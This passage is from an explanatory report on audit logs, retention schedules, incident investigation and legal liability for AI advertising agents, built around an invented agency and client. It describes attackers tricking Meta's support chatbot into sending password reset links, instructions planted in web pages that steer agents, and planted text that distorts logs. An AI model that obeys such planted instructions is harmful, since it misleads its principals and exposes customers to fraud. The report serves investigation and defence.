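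Customers can ask for a copy of their data and, in some circumstances, ask Birch to delete it. Birch may refuse to delete data that a law requires it to keep or that it needs for a legal claim. The vague possibility of a future lawsuit is a weak reason to keep every message. Birch can erase an address from the separate store described earlier without breaking the hash chain.

A customer's right to see the log has limits too. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why staff had looked at his data, but had no general right to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed them to exercise his rights. So an Alder customer could probably find out that Birch's agent used her address for a mailing on 16 November, but she would not automatically be entitled to know that Dana had typed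 the request.

The log should have more than one view, because a full trace could expose sensitive data to people who don't need it, and a short summary might omit the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) proposes giving each group the information it needs, with the same action identifier in every view. Developers need detailed steps and errors, while auditors need permissions, policy versions and decisions. Someone affected by an action may need to know only what was done, under what authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get a mistake corrected.

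Companies seem to give that last group much less attention. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only one clearly described a way to contest an action. Their sample was not representative, and some companies may have unpublished procedures. Still, the gap matters to a buyer who wants to complain about a 90-dollar table. Birch could print an action number on each order or message so that the buyer can ask about the action without seeing the log.

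Within Birch, Dana might see the records for her own clients, and the finance team might see only budgets and charges. Birch should record who opens the full log, because it holds enough information that reading it is a risk. It should also tell its staff what the log is for. If a manager began using it to measure how fast Dana works, that would be a new use of personal data, which may need its own justification and, in some countries, consultation with employees' representatives.

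### Choosing a period when no rule sets one

None of the rules above sets how long Birch must keep its record of an ordinary table ad. The six-month period in the AI Act is a poor basis for choosing one, because it is a minimum for high-risk systems and is unrelated to how long advertising disputes last.

A better method is to start with the latest date on which someone could reasonably need the record. Customers often have about 120 days to dispute a card payment. Someone can usually bring a claim for breach of a written contract up to six years after the breach in New York and England, and up to four years after it in California. Tax law sets its own periods for invoices. Birch should use the longest period that applies to each kind of record, then check whether a version with less personal data would serve the same purpose.

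Suppose New York law governs Alder's contract, which ends on 31 December 2026. The six years for a claim over a breach on the last day would end on 31 December 2032. Birch adds six months, because it may not hear about a claim on the day someone files it, and arrives at 30 June 2033. It does not need its customers' emails for that long. An invented schedule might look like this:

| Record | Keep until | Reason |
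|---|---|---|
| Look-ups and internal steps | 90 days after the run | Finding faults and checking recent platform histories |
| Customer emails that the agent read | Six months after the action | Complaints and card disputes |
| Recipients' addresses in a mailing | One year after the mailing | Complaints and checks on who received it |
| Action records, published ads and approvals | 30 June 2033 | Contract claims |
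| Exports of the platforms' histories | 30 June 2033, without unneeded personal data | Checking the action records |

The shorter periods are judgements, and Birch should write down its reasons for them. In 2021, France's data protection authority recommended that organisations generally keep logs of access to their systems for six months to a year, or longer where a particular risk justifies it. This advice is a useful check on the first three rows, but it doesn't settle how long to keep an approval, because access logs are mainly for security.

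Agent Liability EU suggests listing what each class of log contains, where it is stored, how long it is kept and how to produce it on request. How to produce the log is easy to neglect. A record from 2026 is of little use in 2032 if it opens only in software that Birch stopped paying for in 2028. Birch should export the records in a common format and check each year that a few of them still open.

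Deletion should happen automatically, except during disputes. If Alder complains about the oak-table ad in March, Birch should immediately stop deleting anything connected with it, including the emails due to disappear in May. It should also ask the platform and the model vendor to preserve their copies, since they may keep records for less time. When the dispute ends, the normal schedule resumes. A court could penalise Birch for deleting relevant records after a complaint, even if Birch had followed its schedule.

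### The rules side by side

In this table, the approver can be a person or a firm. "None set" means the rule sets no retention period, though another law may.

| Rule | Party bound | Principal named | Approver named | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Provider of a high-risk system | No | No | At least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | No | No | At least six months |
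| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider of an agent that talks to people | Yes, under the Commission's guidelines | No | None set |
| AI Act, Article 50(4), exception for reviewed text | Deployer | No | The holder of editorial responsibility, but not each reviewer | None set |
| DSA, Article 26 | Platform | Yes, and the payer | No | None set |
| DSA, Article 30 | Marketplace | Yes, the trader | No | Until six months after the relationship ends |
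| DSA, Article 39 | Very large platform | Yes, and the payer, except for removed ads | No | Until one year after the ad last appeared |
| EU political advertising regulation | Sponsor, agency and platform | Yes, the sponsor | No | Seven years for agencies and platforms |
| FINRA Rule 2210 and SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealer | Yes, the firm | Yes, in the firm's records | At least three years |
| UK financial promotions regime | The business that promotes and the firm that approves | Depends on the promotion | An authorised firm | Three, five or six years, or indefinitely |
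| US Telemarketing Sales Rule | Seller and telemarketer | Yes, the seller | No, but the consumer's consent where needed | Five years |
| Taiwan's anti-fraud act | Designated platform | Yes, whoever commissions the ad, and the funder | No | Confirm in the current rules |
| Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act | Designated service | Verified for certain sellers and advertisers | No | Confirm in the current code |
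| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Businesses in a designated sector | No general duty | No | Six years for records of anti-scam work |
| GDPR | Controller and processor | The controller, in its privacy notice | No | No longer than the purpose requires |

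## Reconstructing a scam or a compromised account

When a scam ad appears in a company's advertising account, a thief may have put it there. Criminals were stealing and selling such accounts long before companies connected agents to them, so an investigator should not assume that the agent placed a strange ad just because it has access to the account.

### The trade in stolen ad accounts

*Ad Account Theft* (Mendahun, 2026) reports that the email security company Mimecast has made 6.4 million detections linked to the theft of Meta and Google advertising accounts since May 2022. The figure covers attacks that Mimecast's software noticed among its customers, so it doesn't show how many accounts thieves took. Detections fell from about 1.86 million in the second half of 2025 to 349,000 in the first half of 2026. In March, Vietnam prosecuted 14 people over one of the main programs used to steal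 accounts, but Mendahun concedes that the season or changes to Mimecast's detection could also explain the drop.

A stolen advertising account is usually worth more to thieves than the budget they can drain from it. An account with a years-long record of legitimate paid ads can run ads that platform checks would reject from a new account, so it sells for two to four times as much. Buyers often pay for their scam ads with cards stolen from other people, so the owner's card statement may look normal, and a company that checks only its payments can miss the theft.

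Once inside, thieves typically add their own administrators and reduce the owner's permissions, so an entry for an unknown administrator is one of the first things to look for. The owner can cancel a card within hours but may need months to get the account back. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Account Hijacks On The Rise?* (2025), Craig Skalko described how someone took over his company's Google manager account at 12:30 am, although it had two-factor authentication. The company received emails about an unknown administrator, who then linked another manager account to many of its accounts.

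### Fake AI advertising tools

Some thieves now pose as makers of AI advertising tools. *AI Brand Impersonation Targets Meta Business Accounts Through Malicious Mobile Apps* (Clarke, Archa and Mendahun, 2026) describes apps that used the names of Gemini and ChatGPT, promised help with advertising and collected Facebook logins. Some of the apps were in Apple's App Store.

In October, the browser security company Island exposed a campaign that used websites instead. According to The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026), one site offered an "AI ads manager" under the name of Muse, Meta's personal agent. The site appeared on 16 September, just over a week after Meta launched the real Muse. Each site's "Connect" button opened a fake login window drawn inside the page, with an address bar showing Google's real address. While the victim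 typed, a person running the scam tried the password on the real service and chose which security code to ask for next.

Connecting a genuine agent also starts with a button and a login window, so someone like Dana would have little reason to be suspicious. Agency staff are attractive targets because one login can reach many clients' accounts. According to TecnoAndroid's *Phishing con falsi ChatGPT e Gemini*, the thieves' Telegram channel had received hundreds of entries from victims, though this doesn't mean they got into hundreds of accounts.

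### The HBO Max ads on Reddit

In September 2026, thieves used HBO Max's verified Reddit account to run 108 different ads in 48 hours, according to Hudson Rock's *HBO Max ads on a compromised Reddit account* (2026). Some offered a nonexistent HBO Max app for Mac. People who clicked reached pages with instructions to paste a command into their computer. The command installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

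The ads ran for two days before Alex Cutts, a Reddit user, noticed one and reported it in a cybersecurity forum, according to SC Media's *HBO Max Reddit account compromised, used in 'PasteSwitch' ClickFix attacks*. AdExchanger's *HBO MAX's Reddit Account Was Compromised And Used For Ad Fraud* attributed the discovery to "pure luck". Reddit then locked the account and removed the ads.

This was an account theft, and nobody has reported that an AI agent took part. An unnamed source told AdExchanger that the thieves got in through the account of someone on the HBO Max team. The Russian magazine Хакер (2026) wrote that the method was still unclear. A complete log of the ads HBO Max's own staff placed would not have included the 108 ads, so the company could have found them only by looking at Reddit.

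A simple alert for any link to an unfamiliar address would probably have caught the first ad. Of the 108 ads, 40 led to one fake HBO Max address and 36 to a site with fake AI and programming tools, which a streaming service has little reason to advertise. In AdExchanger's *People Managing Google Ad Campaigns Are Getting Their Accounts Seized By Scammers*, victims of account theft said that their own systems, not Google, had spotted the thefts.

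### Instagram accounts taken through Meta's support chatbot

An account's owner may have no useful records of a theft. From 17 April 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support tool to send a password reset link to their own email address. The tool should have refused any address not already on the account. Meta blamed a bug in separate code that failed to compare the hackers' address with the one on the account, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The hackers could not log in to accounts protected by two-factor authentication.

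Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, more than six weeks after it began. It reported 20,225 affected people in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The New York Times reported about 34,000 accounts, according to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*, but only some 20,000 of those had been compromised.

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that the hackers' claims coincided with the takeover of several well-known accounts, including Sephora's. If Sephora lost its account this way, a complete audit trail of its own posts would not have explained how, and investigators would have needed Meta's records. Meta could see which accounts had had their passwords reset through the tool, which of those lacked two-factor authentication, and which an outsider had probably entered. Even so, it called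 its count of 37 users in Nebraska an upper bound, because some of the logins may have come from the real owners.

### Four explanations for a scam ad

If an agent also uses the account, an investigator has at least four explanations to consider:

- Stolen login or token: an outsider acts with an employee's or the agent's access.
- Hostile text: someone has planted an instruction in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it.
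- Agent error: the agent does the wrong thing although nobody tried to mislead it.
- Misuse of authority: someone with genuine access, such as an employee, places the ad on purpose.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) makes the same distinction between hostile text and agent error, in which only hostile text requires an attacker. The difference can be small. Suppose Birch's agent searches for Alder's oak-table page and picks a scammer's copy of it. The cause is hostile text if the copy contains an instruction for agents to use its address, but agent error if the scammer built the copy only to fool shoppers.

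These records help to separate the explanations:

| Record | Stolen login or token | Hostile text | Agent error | Misuse of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the agent's log | Usually none | Yes | Yes | None if the person worked by hand |
| Client identifier (the app behind the change, in the platform's history) | The platform's website or an unfamiliar app | The agent's app | The agent's app | Either |
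| Login location and device | Often unfamiliar | No new login | No new login | Usually familiar |
| Material the agent read | Nothing relevant | Contains the planted instruction | Contains no such instruction | Nothing relevant |
| Grant for the ad | None | None, unless the approver was also misled | None, unless the approver missed the mistake | None, or one that the person obtained or issued dishonestly |

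No row is enough by itself. A thief who has Dana's password for Birch's own software can ask the agent to place the ad. The log will contain every tool call, the platform will show the agent's app, and the request will appear under Dana's name. Li and colleagues also warn that attackers' text can get into logs and distort them. A planted sentence such as "Lee has approved this link" may appear among genuine entries, so an investigator should look for the approval in Alder's own system.

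### Stopping the ads and saving the evidence

In the invented comparison of Birch's log with Meta's history for November, four ads in Alder's account had no log entry. Suppose Birch opens them on 1 December. They offer Alder's $900 oak table for $190 and link to a copy of Alder's website whose address differs by one letter. Meta's history lists Dana as the creator of all four.

An administrator at Alder should pause the ads immediately. Dana shouldn't do it, because someone else may have Dana's login and Dana is one of the people under investigation. Mendahun advises companies to give two or three trusted people full control of an account, so that one of them can still act if another loses access. Mendahun also recommends pausing every campaign, not just the suspicious ones. This would cost Alder some holiday sales, but a thief may have edited its legitimate ads too.

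The administrator then takes screenshots of the ads and of everyone who has access to the account. This has to come before any clean-up, which will remove the thief's name from the list. Next, Alder and Birch close each way in:

1. End all of Dana's open sessions and revoke the tokens that Dana granted, including the agent's.
2. Change the passwords for Dana's Facebook account and mailbox from a clean computer.
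3. Remove unknown people and partner businesses. Mendahun warns that partners can keep their access after a password change.
4. Remove unfamiliar payment cards and warn the issuers of Alder's own cards.
5. Stop the agent until Birch knows whether it created the ads.

Dana should also switch to a passkey, which works only on the real site. The fake login windows collected codes from both authenticator apps and text messages, so either kind of code is weaker protection than a passkey.

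Birch should then save the records that will disappear first. The look-alike site may go offline within hours of a complaint, and its owner can change it at any time. Dana's browser history is on a laptop that Birch may be about to wipe. Meta's list of active sessions is likely to change as soon as Dana logs out, so the administrator should save the list before ending any sessions. Meta returns only the past week of activity history by default, so Birch should request everything since 1 November. It should also copy the agent's memory and debugging logs and stop their automatic deletion.

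A single screenshot of the look-alike site may be misleading. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* describes scam sites that showed fake news to visitors with Canadian internet addresses and harmless pages to everyone else. The thieves behind the HBO Max ads also varied their pages by device. Birch should therefore open the page from a phone and a computer in the United States, where the ads ran, and record the time, country and device for each copy. It should use spare devices, because the page may contain malware.

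### Building one timeline

Birch now puts the saved records in order of time and notes where each entry comes from. The result might look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November, 15:58 | Dana receives an invitation to try an AI advertising tool | Birch's mail gateway |
| 25 November, 16:04 | Dana's browser opens the tool's website | Dana's laptop |
| 25 November, 16:07 | Someone signs in as Dana from an unfamiliar device abroad | Meta's login records |
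| 25 November, 16:20 | An unknown person becomes an administrator of Alder's account | Meta's activity history |
| 26 November, 02:11 to 02:34 | Someone creates four ads under Dana's name on Meta's website | Meta's activity history |
| 26 November, 02:00 to 03:00 | The agent sends no calls to Meta | The gateway that holds the agent's token |
| 1 December, 14:10 | Birch finds the four ads | Birch's monthly comparison |
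| 1 December, 14:25 | Alder pauses all campaigns | Meta's activity history |

The source column matters because Birch would have a reason to prefer some explanations over others. Four of the eight entries come from Birch's systems or staff, counting the entries about the laptop and the comparison. The other four, including those about the login, the administrator and the ads, come from Meta.

Birch's first reconciliation covered only ads. Birch should now reconcile the list of people with access, the payment cards, the budgets and the audience lists in the same way, and repeat the work for every other client that Dana's login could reach. If everyone is looking at Alder's account, an unknown administrator in another client's account, such as a lamp shop's, would be easy to miss.

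### Testing each explanation

Someone other than Dana should list what should appear in the timeline if each explanation is true, then check. Hostile text and agent error both require the agent to have created the ads. The agent's log has no entry for them, but this is weak evidence because a harness can lose entries. There is better evidence in Meta's history, which recorded its own website as the route, and at the gateway, which passed on no calls from the agent that night. The agent therefore did not create the ads, unless someone had taken its token or given it another route.

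Whether a thief used Dana's account or Dana acted dishonestly, Meta's history would show Dana's name and the agent's log would show nothing. The foreign login suggests a thief, but location is poor evidence. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that the Instagram hackers used a VPN to match the account owner's region. A dishonest employee could also use a VPN to look like a foreign thief.

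The order of events is more convincing. Dana's browser opened the fake tool three minutes before the unfamiliar device signed in, and whoever was using that device then added an administrator, which Dana had no obvious need to do. Dana could have staged all this, but it would have taken planning. Birch can reasonably conclude that a thief probably used Dana's login, and should say that it has not ruled out misuse by Dana. Payment records from the fake shop might settle the matter, but Birch would probably need the police to get them.

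### Finding every ad and every affected person

Birch should search for the fake shop's address across all its clients' accounts and in the platforms' public ad archives, because reporting the four ads one by one can leave others running. When researchers from New York University and Radboud University reported one Google ad that led to a malicious site, Google removed it, but the other 41 ads for the same site kept running, according to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google's transparency tool, even after they're reported* (2026).

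Searching for one address may not be enough either, because scammers change addresses often. A search for the address behind 40 of the HBO Max ads would have missed the other 68. Birch should also search by image, text, payment card and the unknown administrator's name, and save each ad before reporting it.

The people who saw the ads are harder to find. Meta can tell Alder how many people an ad reached but not their names, so Alder knows only about buyers who complain. AdExchanger points out that platforms could notify everyone who clicked on a scam ad, but none do. Alder should ask Meta to do so anyway and put a warning on its own website. If the thief could open customer lists in the account, those customers need a separate warning.

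Birch must tell Alder and any other affected clients promptly, without waiting for a final explanation. Alder may also have to notify regulators, and the deadline often runs from discovery, so the entry for 14:10 on 1 December could matter. Meta's letter to Nebraska is a useful model in one respect, because it gave a number and explained why the true one might be lower. Birch could write that four ads ran for up to six days and that it is still checking the accounts of Dana's other clients.

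### When the linked page changes after approval

Now suppose all four ads are in the agent's log, Lee approved them, and every value on Meta matches the approval. The ads link to a holiday-sale page that an outside company hosts for Alder. On 27 November, someone changes the page's payment button so that it sends buyers to the fake shop.

Nobody has edited the ads, so Meta's history shows no change and the ads still match the log. Birch needs the copies of the page saved at Lee's approval and at activation. If both have the correct payment button and today's page does not, someone changed the page afterwards. The next step is to check the hosting company's records, which should show which login changed the page and from where. The same four explanations apply there, especially if another agent maintains Alder's website.

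The saved copies could also be misleading. The Cloud Security Alliance describes 1Campaign, a service that hides malicious pages from Google's ad reviewers but shows them to ordinary visitors. If the page was already malicious on 16 November, it could have shown a harmless version to Lee and to Birch's software. Copies from several devices and networks would make this less likely but could not rule it out.

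Birch could detect such changes earlier by checking the live page every day and comparing its final web address, price and payment button destination with those in the approved copy. Comparing fingerprints of the whole page would be less useful, because changes in prices and stock levels would produce constant false alarms.

### Which missing field leaves which question open

Nian and colleagues' result about missing fields also applies to these investigations. Each row below covers a case where no other surviving record contains the same fact.

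| Question | Missing field | What the investigator cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent create the unlogged ads? | The app behind each change | An unlogged action by the agent and an ad that someone made by hand |
| Did Dana or a thief create them? | The session and device behind the change | Two people using the same login |
| Did hostile text steer the agent? | A copy of what the agent read | A planted instruction and the agent's own error |
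| Did Lee approve this link? | The link in the grant | The approved ad and one with a substituted link |
| Was the page honest when Lee approved it? | A copy of the page from that time | A later change and a scam that Lee missed |
| Who changed the page? | The login in the hosting company's log | A thief, an employee and another agent |

Having the field does not guarantee an answer, as the login location shows.

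### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

Investigators sometimes have the text that agents produced but no log of which agent wrote it. Someone may have copied the text into an email or a support ticket, which removes the technical details, or several companies may each hold part of the record. Nian and colleagues report experiments with a method called implicit execution tracing, which can recover some of this information from the text itself.

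The method must be in place before the agents write anything. As each agent generates text, the software uses a secret key to slightly change the probabilities of its next words, leaving a statistical pattern that readers do not notice. An auditor with the register of keys later moves a window along the text, scores each stretch for each agent's pattern, and looks for points where the best match changes, which mark where one agent's passage ends and another's begins.

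The experiments used groups of four to six agents, which passed work along a chain, through a central agent or down a tree. The method attributed 81.8 to 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right agent. The recovered passages overlapped well with the real ones, scoring 0.814 to 0.843 on a measure that divides the length two passages share by the total length they cover. For example, if an agent wrote words 1 to 100 and the method attributed words 11 to 110 to it, they would share 90 words out of 110, for a score of 0.82. A third score, for how well the method recovered the order of the agents' passages, was 0.912 to 0.949.

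The team also tested the method on text they had damaged by removing the agents' names, shuffling the boundaries between turns or replacing sensitive information with placeholders. With all names removed, the method identified the responsible agent in only 21.51 to 24.45 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 4.17 per cent for other methods. That is clearly better, but still far too unreliable to justify blaming a particular agent.

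At its best, the method identifies who wrote each passage and recovers the order of passages in the finished text. It does not show who published a passage or which agents communicated with each other. Nian and colleagues also state that it cannot check whether an action followed a policy or repair an altered record.

The method would help little with Alder's four scam ads. A seven-word ad is probably too short to contain a reliable pattern, and a thief who copied an old ad from Birch's agent would copy its pattern too. The method would be more useful if several of Birch's agents had written a long buying guide together and one had inserted the fake shop's address. Birch could then identify the agent that probably wrote that passage and examine what it had been reading.

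## From the record to responsibility

Investigators may establish that Birch's agent listed Alder's 900-dollar table at 90 dollars, but Alder, Birch and the agent's supplier may still disagree about who should pay. The answer depends partly on the records and partly on legal rules that apply even if nobody kept records.

### The argument that accountability needs auditability

Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Their argument has five steps:

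1. A system is accountable if an auditor can determine from its records whether it complied with a policy, and who or what was responsible for any violation.
2. A verdict that the auditor can defend has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and what protects the records from alteration.
3. Each part needs its own evidence, and any one can be missing while the other four are present.
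4. A system is auditable if it provides enough trustworthy evidence for all five.
5. Without auditability, at least one part of the verdict is therefore missing or untrustworthy, so the system is not accountable.

The conclusion follows, but mostly because the first step defines accountability as something an auditor can do with records, which makes it nearly true by definition that accountability needs records. The fourth step also leaves "enough" largely undefined. Nian and colleagues let each organisation set its own thresholds, such as the share of actions its log must cover, and concede that they have no evidence on how high these should be. They also have not carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

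Better-behaved models will still need audits, because many failures come from tools, outside services and human approvals. If Alder's product data contains the wrong price, an agent that follows its instructions perfectly will publish it, and without records nobody can tell that the agent was not at fault.

### Liability without a log

A stronger objection is that the law already holds businesses responsible for what their software does, whether or not they keep a log. The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest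 and fees. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

Courts have since applied similar reasoning to public posts. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI because its chatbot Grok had posted a false statement on X about a campaign group's funding. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement.

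*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), states that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the law behind it is. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

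In one of the CMA's examples, a marketing campaign, prices should include all unavoidable charges, offers should be genuine, and someone with appropriate experience should regularly review what the agent publishes. Alder's approved ad reads "Solid oak table, 900 dollars plus delivery", and delivery costs 60 dollars. If Alder ran a British version and buyers could not avoid the delivery charge, the ad would probably break the rule on prices. Birch's log would show that the agent had published exactly what Lee approved, but that would not be a defence.

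The same is true in English private law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers chaired by one of England's most senior judges, published the legal statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It concludes that people harmed by AI already have remedies in areas such as contract, negligence, product liability and misrepresentation, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). A business cannot escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it, Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier ones.

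So the objection succeeds if "accountable" means "liable". But accountability has purposes other than compensating victims, and those need more evidence. Suppose 40 people order the table at 90 dollars. Their order confirmations would let a court work out what Alder owes them without opening Birch's log. To recover the money from Birch, however, Alder has to show that the mistake arose at Birch and not in its own product data. Paying the customers also would not prevent a repeat. That requires finding the cause, because a typing error in the product data, a digit dropped by the agent and a hostile web page all need different remedies.

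Even compensation sometimes depends on records. Where the parties have no contract, negligence law often determines who pays, and a victim must then prove that somebody's carelessness caused the loss, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, said that it "needs to be easier to legally prove what caused AI harm", according to *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms*. Nian and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong when applied to liability, but it holds up well for finding fault and preventing repeats.

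### When Birch's agent can bind Alder

In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for another. Birch is Alder's agent in this sense, but the software is not, because it has no legal personality. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce also starts from AI's lack of legal personality, and that responsibility therefore has to fall on people and companies.

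Whether Birch can commit Alder to a purchase depends on Birch's authority, which can be actual or apparent. Birch has actual authority to do what Alder has permitted, or what Alder has led Birch to reasonably believe it permits. Birch has apparent authority to do what Alder has led an outsider to reasonably believe Birch may do.

Suppose Alder tells a home-decorating site that Birch buys its advertising, without mentioning a limit. Birch's software then orders space at $2,000 a day, although Alder's contract with Birch allows only $200. Birch had no actual authority for the order, but Alder may still have to pay because of what it told the site. Alder can then try to recover the excess from Birch.

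The delegation records show Birch's actual authority, but the evidence of apparent authority is in Alder's own dealings with the site, which never pass through Birch's harness. Apparent authority has to come from something Alder said or did, so a message from the software saying it acts for Alder is not enough.

Alder can also become bound by an unauthorised ad after it is placed. If Lee knowingly lets the ad run because it is selling tables, a court may treat this as ratification, which has roughly the same effect as permission in advance. This is another reason to record a later approval under its own date, since it may change who pays without changing whether Birch followed the rule at the time.

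### How the parties may share the cost

| Party | Why it might have to pay | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, the principal | The ad makes claims about its product | The published ad and Alder's product data |
| Birch, the agency | It broke its contract, worked carelessly or should have known that the ad was deceptive | The grant, the tool calls and the policy in force |
| The agent's vendor | It broke its contract or supplied defective software | The model and harness versions, and what the agent read |
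| The platform | It changed the ad or broke a duty of its own | The ad as Birch sent it and as the public saw it |
| Lee, the approver | Alder may claim that Lee acted carelessly or exceeded Lee's authority | The approval screen and the values on it |

Several of them can be liable for the same ad. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against an advertiser for a deceptive ad even if nobody intended to deceive. It can also act against an agency that helped make the ad and knew, or should have known, that it was deceptive. So Birch can't rely on Alder's approval if the product data in Birch's own log contradicts the ad.

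Birch will often find it hard to pass the cost to the company that made the model. The taskforce concludes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, which covers the draft version, a business cannot be vicariously liable for the AI itself as an employer is for an employee. An employer can, however, be liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. If Dana gave the agent unlimited access to Alder's account, the claim against Birch would concern what Dana did.

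Platforms protect themselves mainly through their terms. Meta's terms make advertisers solely responsible for edits made by Meta's AI. Those terms bind Alder, but they don't bind a customer who believed an invented discount. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for content that others provide. Courts have not settled how far it protects a platform when its own AI wrote the text.

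Between Alder and Birch, the contract matters most. It should specify who pays if the agent exceeds its limits, if Alder supplies wrong data, or if a platform changes an approved ad. It can't take away a customer's rights against Alder, but it can entitle Alder to reimbursement.

The contract could also include Nian and colleagues' Auditability Card, six questions that a supplier answers about its system. The questions are about the actions it records, the phases it covers, the policies an auditor can check, the chain of responsibility, the protection against alteration, and what happens when logs are missing. The sample answers for Aegis, the tool that checks calls before they run, show why it is worth asking about more than whether the logs are signed. Aegis signs its records, but it traces only part of the chain back to the original requester and has no built-in way to recover missing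 logs.

### Who answers for a mistake in the advertising industry

The advertising industry has not agreed on how to divide this responsibility. The issue was a main topic at the first annual meeting of the Agentic Advertising Organization in May 2026, according to Digiday's *Accountability in adland's agentic era?*. The chief executive of Ebiquity, a media consultancy, asked who is legally responsible when a buyer's or seller's agent makes a mistake. He suggested the model's maker, the company that licenses or maintains the agent, and the exchange where the agents deal with each other.

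The advertiser and agency remain parties to the contract when they start using agents, so the choice is narrower than it may seem. The hard cases are those in which two agents interpret the same message differently. Suppose Birch's agent asks a publisher's agent for "up to 2,000 dollars" of space, meaning the total for the campaign, and the publisher's agent treats it as a daily budget. Both sides' logs could be accurate. A court would need the full messages from both sides to interpret the exchange, much as it does when two people misunderstand an email.

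People at the meeting did agree on some safeguards. One group's spokesperson expressed the general view by saying, "An agent shouldn't evaluate its own work." Jonathan Whiteside, an executive at the agency Dept, later told Digiday that "every deliverable has an accountable human", whether AI or a junior employee did the work. This is a sensible promise to clients because it stops an agency from blaming its software. But if the agency decides afterwards which human was accountable, it may choose somebody who had little control over the result.

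### What an approval record proves about Lee

Lee's grant shows that someone using Lee's account permitted the ad, but not that Lee understood it. For Zhao, a finding on the records also cannot establish legal responsibility. An auditor may find that every ad had a valid grant, and a court may still decide that Alder gave Lee an impossible job.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human in a complex automated system may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with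 little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then suddenly returned control to them.

An approval system can put Lee in the same position. Lee's name is on every grant, but the trail may not name the person who decided how many ads Lee should check or how the screen should look. A more detailed log of Lee's clicks could make this worse, because it would record Lee's haste more precisely than the reasons for it.

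Suppose Lee approved 180 ads on the Friday before a sale, taking an average of 12 seconds each, and one of them listed the table at 90 dollars. With only the grant, Alder might conclude that Lee was careless. These records would give a fairer account:

- the approval screen exactly as Lee saw it, including anything it left out
- the number of requests that day and the deadline for answering them
- Lee's power to reject or change an ad, and what happened after earlier rejections
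- any warnings Lee gave about the workload or the software, and the replies
- the name of the manager who set the workload and chose the design
- any changes to the ad after Lee approved it

If the screen did not show the price, Lee could not have caught the mistake. If Lee had asked for help two weeks earlier and a manager had refused, the manager would bear much of the responsibility. The records could also count against Lee, for example if the price was in large type and Lee had only three ads to check that day. Lee should be able to get a copy of the records, because Alder may be reluctant to produce any that embarrass its managers.

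### Agent logs as evidence in US courts

If Alder sues Birch in a US federal court, the judge will apply the Federal Rules of Evidence (published by the U.S. House of Representatives, with amendments up to December 2024) to decide whether the jury may see the log. The jury will then decide how much to believe it.

Birch has to show that the log is what Birch claims it is. It can call a witness who knows the system or, under Rule 902(13), provide a qualified person's certificate that the system produces an accurate result. If it uses a certificate, it must give the other side written notice and a chance to inspect the record. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* lists data from an app and a security system's entry records as examples of what the rule covers, and both resemble an agent's log.

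According to LexBlog, a certificate for a computer's record of a connected USB device would have to describe how the operating system records such connections, why the result is accurate, and how the printout reflects it. Birch's certificate should therefore explain how its harness writes an entry and what happens to failed calls. An honest witness would struggle to write such a certificate for a harness that silently drops rejected replies, as SWE-agent did in tests.

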